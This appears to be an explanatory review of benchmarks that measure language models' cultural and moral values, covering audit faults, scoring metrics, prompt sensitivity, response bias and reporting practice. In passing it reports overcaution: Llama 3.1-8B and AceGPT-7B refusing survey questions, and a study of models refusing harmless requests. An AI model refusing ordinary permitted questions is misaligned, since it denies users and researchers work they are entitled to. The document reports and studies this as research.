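AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, examined what they describe as 20 benchmarks, although their table has 21 entries. They looked for six faults:

| Fault | What the builders did | Entries with the fault, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Platform bias | Relied on online sources whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male | 20 |
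| Annotators as representatives | Let a few people speak for a whole group | 16 |
| Moral simplification | Reduced moral judgment to a rating or a choice between fixed options | 7 |
| Nation as culture | Treated a country's borders as a culture's borders | 6 |
| Assumed consensus | Took the majority's answer as correct and disagreement as error | 6 |
| Missing context | Asked about conduct without its history or circumstances | 4 |

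Having few annotators is only part of the problem. Under cultural consensus theory, nine informants can be enough if the group has one shared set of answers and the researcher checks that it does. According to the audit, benchmark builders assume this agreement and often reveal little about who the annotators were. A Thai annotator answers as someone of a particular age, class and religion, and one benchmark in the audit puts Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore under a single label.

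Counts such as "16 of 21" are a poor guide to how common these faults are across the field. AlKhamissi and colleagues picked the benchmarks by hand and left out several that they thought had made real progress, including PRISM. They say the work is qualitative and meant to clarify concepts, which is a reasonable defense of this selection. Several entries, such as BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, test for stereotypes and don't attribute moral values to a culture. Another, CoCo-LM, is a method for training language models.

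The authors also made the judgments themselves, and they mention no independent coder in describing their methods. Curry's team, which coded ethnographies, at least measured how often a third person agreed. Some of the audit's entries look doubtful. The audit does not fault *NormAd* for treating nations as cultures, although *NormAd* sorts its reference answers by country. In the text, the authors criticise BBQ and a benchmark called CASA for missing context, but their table marks neither with that fault. Another reader could easily reach different totals. The six faults are more useful as a checklist than as a tally, because a reader can check a given benchmark for each one.

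AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that social scientists help lead a project from choosing the questions to scoring, and that community members design scenarios and identify the disputes that matter. Nationality would be one label alongside others such as region, religion or migration. Annotators could explain their answers, express doubt and disagree. Where a community has several answers, published datasets would record several, along with who gave them. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite FLEAD as an example of a technique that preserves minority views by modelling each annotator separately.

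These proposals follow from the faults, but the audit does not test whether they produce better benchmarks. They also leave open who should represent a community that helps to design a benchmark. Choosing those people raises the same questions as choosing spokespersons for any other description of a culture.

### One item under two designs

An invented item shows what a builder gains and loses by recording disagreement. A woman leaves a husband who has gambled away the family's savings, and her parents take her in. The question is whether she did wrong. In an invented country, 300 adults answer in their own words, and researchers sort the answers:

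| | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong only if she did not first ask the elders to mediate | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men over 45 | 52 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Women over 45 | 37 | 22 | 8 | 8 |
| Men aged 18–45 | 38 | 22 | 10 | 5 |
| Women aged 18–45 | 17 | 46 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 144 | 100 | 32 | 24 |

Under the first design, the builder leaves out the 24 people who declined to answer and publishes the majority's answer. Of the remaining 276 people, 144 (52%) answered "wrong", so that is the reference answer. If the builder had counted all 300 people, "wrong" would have had only 48%, which is not a majority. A model that answers "not wrong" fails the item, even though most of the younger women gave the same answer.

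Few benchmark builders would pay 300 people to produce a one-word label. Suppose they hire three annotators and allow only "wrong" and "not wrong". If they draw the three at random from the people who gave one of those answers, the majority will say "not wrong" about 37% of the time. If all three are younger women, that rises to about 82%. Users could not tell from the published label which panel produced it or how easily it could have gone the other way.

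Under the second design, the builder publishes the whole table and describes how the researchers found the participants. The builder might also report that 240 of the 300 expected most others to say "wrong", to separate the perceived norm from personal values. A model could then pass by reporting that opinion is divided, that most younger women see nothing wrong, and that some people care mainly about whether she went to the elders.

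| | Majority label | Record of positions and holders |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for 1,000 items, at 50 items per person | 60 people, with three answers per item | 6,000 people, with 300 answers per item |
| Comparison between countries | Easy to calculate, but a shift from 49% to 51% reverses the answer | Possible for shares of each answer, but harder where countries need different groups or options |
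| Information lost | The size of the minority, who disagrees, conditions and refusals | The views of groups too small or too hard to reach, and any reasons the sorting ignored |

The figures are for one country, so a benchmark covering 75 countries would need 450,000 people under the second design, though it could use fewer items. Countries are also harder to compare than the table suggests. Age and sex exist everywhere, but caste matters in India and not in Finland, and the answer about elders makes sense only where elders mediate. Using the same categories for every country would lose some of the detail that justified the expense. Publishing detailed records could also put participants at risk, since people in a small village may be able to identify the one young widow who defended the woman.

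Neither design fixes a bad translation or makes a frightened participant speak freely. But a builder who keeps the record can still calculate a majority label from it, and recalculate that label if users object to leaving out the 24 people who declined. Someone with only the label cannot tell that 100 people thought the woman did nothing wrong.

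## What a model's score against a culture shows

A benchmark builder with reference answers must still decide how to measure how far a model's replies are from them. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 earlier studies that asked models survey questions. He names a method of comparing the model with people for 16 of them, and those 16 used eight kinds of score. The choice of score matters because two reasonable scores can rank the same models in opposite order.

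### Scores that disagree

Suppose a question has K options, numbered in order. Let pₖ be the share of people in a country who choose option k, and qₖ the share of a model's replies that do so when researchers ask many times. The common scores are:

- *Distance between means:* the difference between the model's average answer and the country's. To combine questions with different scales, researchers usually convert answers to a range from 0 to 1 and average the differences or their squares.
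- *Correlation across items:* how closely the model's answers rise and fall with the country's averages from question to question. With xⱼ and yⱼ for the model's answer and the country's average on question j, and x̄ and ȳ for their means over all questions, r = Σ(xⱼ − x̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xⱼ − x̄)² × Σ(yⱼ − ȳ)²).
- *Distance between answer distributions:* how far the two lists of shares differ. The simplest version is the total variation distance, ½(|p₁ − q₁| + … + |p_K − q_K|), which is the share of replies that would have to change for the lists to match.

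As with people's ratings, a model's answers can correlate perfectly with a country's and still be far from them. If the model is five points more permissive than the country on every question, the correlation is still 1.

The other two scores can conflict when a country is divided. Suppose 45% of people answer "no" to a question, 10% "depends" and 45% "yes", coded 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2. One model always answers "depends" and another always answers "no".

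| Score (lower is closer) | Always "depends" | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The first model is perfect if we compare means. It does much worse than the second on total variation, because it gives an answer that nine people in ten reject. It also does worse on the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each list of shares with the midpoint between them. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's accuracy as 1 minus this divergence, which would give the first model 0.24 and the second 0.65. The *Wasserstein distance* also counts how many steps along the scale each answer has to move, here divided by the two steps available. The first model does slightly better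 on this measure, because its answer, "depends", is never more than one step from anybody's.

Neither model describes the country well. A model that answered "yes" half the time and "no" half the time would have a distance between means of 0 and a total variation distance of only 0.10. But researchers who record only one reply per question cannot detect that split. With one reply, the lowest possible total variation distance here is 0.55, and a randomly chosen citizen would average about 0.59.

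Scores for real models also conflict. Libovický asked four small open models 143 World Values Survey questions, varying how the models produced their answers. The squared distance between means correlated at only 0.47 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a relative of the Jensen–Shannon measure. How a model produced its answers mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and chose its words partly at random, its squared distance from Americans was 0.022, similar to the distance between two Western countries. When it reasoned but always chose the most probable next word, the distance was 0.188, compared with only 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

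### How much the wording moves the answer

Researchers can measure this kind of instability before they interpret a score. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and placed the models among 88 countries. They repeated one prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that start off a model's random choices. They also tried 30 versions of the instructions, in a neutral, friendly or combative tone and with slightly different descriptions of the imagined respondent. For each model and question they then calculated

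noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. Above 1, the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models.

Of the 117 model–question pairs with a usable ratio, 49 (42%) were above 1 and 14 were above 2. The abortion question was the least reliable. A change of tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. More capable models did not always give steadier answers. GPT-4o exceeded the threshold on six questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini exceeded it on two.

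Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama 3.1-8B refused to rate abortion or homosexuality under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B, which its developers trained for Arabic, refused the question about national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad point out that training a model to avoid sensitive subjects removes the answers that best distinguish one culture from another.

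However, the ratio's denominator measures how much models differ from one another, not how much cultures differ, so Nguyen and Ahmad's name for it, the "cultural signal", is misleading. If rewording typically moves a model's answer on homosexuality by 0.8 points and the models' averages typically differ by 0.5, the ratio is 1.6 and the question fails as a way of telling these models apart. But if countries' averages typically differ by 2 points, the question may still show that a model is closer to a permissive country than to a strict one. Conversely, if a few weak models give wild answers, the spread between models grows and every steady model's ratio improves, regardless of how much countries differ.

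The pooled figures can also hide how much a single model's answers vary. The question on homosexuality had a low median ratio of 0.57, partly because four models always answered 10. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first in 25 of 29 rewordings, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points on the ten-point scale. The 42% figure is also weak evidence about the best current systems, because nine of the twelve models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

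Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already found similar instability in five models that were then among the strongest. For 180 agree–disagree questions from GlobalOpinionQA, they reversed the order of the options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread between countries is a better yardstick than the spread between models, because a shift of that size can change which country a model seems to resemble. People's answers also depend on the order of options, though, and the comparison does not show how much their answers to these 180 questions would shift if the order were reversed.

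In a second test, Khan and colleagues had the models judge pairs of job application letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results considerably, as did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The effect of the assigned role is harder to call noise, because a career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably want different things from a letter.

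Khan and colleagues' clearest example tests earlier research which had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare countries in pairs, first on a four-point scale that forced a preference, and found a ranking. When they added a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared. The forced answers may still reveal a slight leaning, but they cannot show that the model would act on it when free not to choose.

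Khan and colleagues also found that models instructed to answer as people from a given country were further from the human data than the countries were from one another, by a factor of 1.9 with the best prompts. The method of comparison probably produces some of that gap, because a country's result summarises hundreds of people, whereas a model's reply to each question is one point on the scale. An individual German would also lie further from the German average than the French average does. The researchers caution that their work does not show such evaluations to be fundamentally invalid.

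### Reversed questions

A model can also answer consistently for the wrong reason. Psychologists check for this with reversed items. An anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool", while someone who favours high numbers will give high numbers to both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this in two equations. If θ is the trait, b the respondent's bias towards high numbers and m the middle of the scale, then

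average on ordinary items = θ + b

average on reversed items = 2m − θ + b

On a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait of 4 and no bias averages 4 on one set of items and 2 on the other. A respondent with a trait of 3 and a bias of 1 averages 4 on both. Across many respondents, the two averages should correlate negatively if people differ mainly in the trait, and positively if they differ mainly in bias.

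Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared the results with those of 20,993 people. Across the five traits, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among people and from +0.61 to +0.81 among models. They calculated that bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number to every question.

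These percentages describe differences between models, so they would also be high if every model had nearly the same personality and only the biases varied. They are still a serious reason not to rank models by such questionnaires. Capable models were less biased than other models but more biased than people. On a measure that also covered attitudes to risk, the average bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for ten commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude models, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

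Meyer and colleagues did not test moral values, but the World Values Survey's questions about justifiable acts look vulnerable because all nineteen put the permissive answer at the high end of the scale. A model that tends to choose high numbers would appear permissive about everything from divorce to bribery. Researchers could detect this by reversing the scale for a random half of the questions, which Meyer and colleagues suggest but have not tried.

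A similar flaw affects *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that avoids rating scales. It has 224 short scenarios in which a model chooses between two defensible actions, one more secular or more "emancipative" than the other. The paper reports that the ranking of twenty models largely held when the researchers changed the language, topic, randomness of the replies or role the model played. But the secular or emancipative action was the second option in 129 of the 141 scenarios where an automatic check could identify it, and the order of options never changed in the main test. A model that tends to pick the second option would score as secular and emancipative in every language. A pilot study found no substantial order effect, but the records of its sample size and results did not survive.

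Even a questionnaire that passes internal checks may not reveal how a model behaves. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about habits that models have, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The 25 models' answers were highly reliable. Contreras then had 151 people rate what the models did in ordinary conversations, and the ratings correlated with the models' descriptions of themselves at only 0.09 on average. The raters saw clear differences in how cautious the models were, but these did not match the models' own accounts of their caution (a correlation of −0.14). A benchmark that asks a model whether divorce is justifiable may therefore be a poor predictor of what the model tells a user who wants to leave her husband.

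### Matching the average and losing the minority

Developers can raise a model's score by training it on survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, did this to six small models with World Values Survey data from 14 countries. They then had each model play respondents of a given country, sex, age, class and education, and compared its answers with those of real people. On questions with ordered options they gave partial credit:

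similarity = 1 − |model's option − person's option| / (number of options − 1)

They also used this formula to measure diversity, as the average dissimilarity between a model's answers for people from different countries.

Training brought every model closer to the human answers but made the models' answers less diverse. Diversity was between 17 and 32 before training and below 11 afterwards, compared with 37.9 among the real respondents. On average, the models used two or three different options per question before training and between one and two afterwards, while people used 3.6. Asked how far they trust people of another nationality, most humans chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time.

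Partial credit can hide such a collapse. In the country split 45–10–45, a model that always says "depends" earns an average of 0.55 when compared with each citizen, while a real citizen compared with randomly chosen compatriots earns about 0.51. The model scores higher because its answer is never entirely wrong for anyone. Partial credit does not explain every case, because on the trust question "trust somewhat" would have earned more than the answer the models settled on. The study covers only one training method and no large models, so other methods might preserve more variety.

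A model can match a population's average answers without matching how those answers correlate. People who give religion a large role in public life, for example, may also tend to think mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations between countries and between each country and the models, treating each conversation with a model as one respondent. Pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95 on his measure, while models differed from people by roughly 1.1 to 2.1. The Mistral setup that best matched American averages was also among those whose answers were too strongly correlated. It differed from Americans by 1.62 on this measure, well above the largest difference between any two of the countries.

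### Tests of newer models

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested larger and more recent systems on 101 World Values Survey questions in 13 combinations of country and language. They asked each question in four ways: in the local language alone, after the user mentioned being from the country, with an instruction to answer as someone from there, and with a request to predict how such a person would answer. The table gives the average distance from the human answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

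| Model | Language only | User's country given | Role play | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.341 | 0.336 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.319 | 0.292 | 0.291 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.348 | 0.324 | 0.309 | 0.291 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.345 | 0.324 | 0.297 | 0.283 |

Claude was the closest of the four models when the prompt named no country, and marginally the furthest when the prompt asked for a prediction. This is partly because the prompt that names no country tests whether a model's own answers match a country's values, while the prediction prompt tests whether the model can describe those values accurately. Anyone reporting a single benchmark score therefore needs to state which of these it measures.

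The prediction test also scored GPT-5.4 and Gemini on different sets of questions, because GPT-5.4 gave a usable answer to 97% and Gemini to 79%. The 21,008 replies include exactly one for each combination of question, country, prompt and model. As with the divided country, one reply cannot match a spread of opinion, so part of every distance in the table comes from disagreement among people rather than the model's mistakes.

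Naming the country helped the models most on religion, and helped little or not at all for Britain, Canada and the United States. The models did well on Jordan, Egypt and India, but poorly on trust in institutions. Wedgwood and colleagues infer that models capture the large, familiar contrasts between countries better than the fine ones. Even these models are behind the leading models of December 2026, which may be more consistent or more accurate, but their makers cannot assume so without running the same tests.

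### Patterns that survive

Critics have mostly shown that these scores are imprecise, but an imprecise instrument can still detect a large difference. In 2024, Yan Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the cultural map near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. In Nguyen and Ahmad's replication, all ten models that received a position on the map were in its self-expression half, whether their developers were American, French or Chinese. Both friendly and combative instructions tended to move them further in that direction.

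A tendency to pick high numbers probably doesn't explain this lean. On the survey's scales, a high number means tolerance on the question about homosexuality, but unhappiness, distrust and unwillingness to sign petitions on three other questions used for the same axis. The lean also appears with other questions and scoring methods, since Wightman and colleagues found models closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians on the European Social Survey.

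Jian and colleagues found a related inequality across 59 countries. Models reproduced people's answers more accurately for richer and more technologically advanced countries. This measures how accurately models predict a population's answers, which is easy to confuse with how closely the models' own answers resemble that population's. A model that gave nearly the same spread of answers for every country would score best where opinion happened to be closest to that spread.

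It is less clear what causes the lean. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that it comes partly from using a short questionnaire in English. The *GYROval* results count somewhat against this. When Didenko and colleagues gave eleven models the same scenarios in Russian, ten moved slightly further towards the emancipative side, although no single model's shift was large enough to be sure of. The options were in the same order in both languages, so a preference for the second one should largely cancel out when the results are compared.

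The defence therefore supports broad statements, like saying that a model leans towards self-expression values, but not precise ones, like saying that it is closer to Denmark than to Canada. *GYROval* shows the same limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second on both axes in all four roles, but one Russian model, T-Lite, moved from nineteenth place to fourth on the emancipative axis when its role changed.

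### What to report with a score

Varying the prompt is the easiest check. A benchmark builder can reverse the order of the options, try several wordings and include a neutral choice, then publish the range of scores as well as the average. In Libovický's tests, about 100 repetitions were enough for stable averages, but estimating the full distribution took several hundred. Some differences are worth reporting separately. In *GYROval*, the models chose the secular or emancipative action 80% of the time when judging somebody else's conduct, but 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf. An average of the two would describe neither situation, and a model may have good reason to be more cautious when it acts for someone else.

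A score also needs a human baseline, and the right one depends on how many replies researchers collected from the model. If they collected many replies per question, they can split the country's respondents into two random halves and measure the distance between the halves. With 600 people in each half of the 45–10–45 country, chance alone would produce a total variation distance of about 0.03, so a model that reached 0.03 would be as accurate as the survey can show. If they collected one reply per question, it is fairer to compare the model with single citizens, whose average distance would be 0.59. Researchers can also compare the model's error with the distance between two real countries, to see whether it is more like the gap between Britain and the United States or the one between Germany and Iran.

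Error bars should reflect the number of questions, because the questions are a sample of all those the builder might have asked. If a model's error averages 0.20 over ten questions, with a standard deviation of 0.20, the margin of error is about 0.14. With 100 comparable questions, it would be about 0.04. Someone who asked the original ten questions 30 times each and treated the 300 replies as independent would calculate a margin of 0.02, but the repetitions would add no information about other questions. Didenko and colleagues counted scenarios instead of replies because their models gave nearly the same reply on all 30 repetitions. They calculate that counting replies would have made their standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

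Questions that divide a country need to be scored separately from those on which most people agree. A benchmark might have 60 questions on which 90% of people agree and 40 on which they split evenly between two answers. One model might always give the majority's answer, or either answer when there is no majority. Another might split its answers 70–30 on every question, favoring the majority's answer where there is one.

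| Total variation distance | Agreed questions | Split questions | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority's answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Always a 70–30 split | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second model scores higher overall but does not identify which questions are controversial. The first gives the majority view wherever there is one, but does not indicate that anyone disagrees. Scoring against a single consensus answer, as Pothugunta and Lalor did, would hide this difference, and in the 45–10–45 country a rounded average would make "depends" the correct reply. A developer who sees both columns could use the first model to look up customs that nearly everyone accepts, and would know not to use it for a country's views on divorce.
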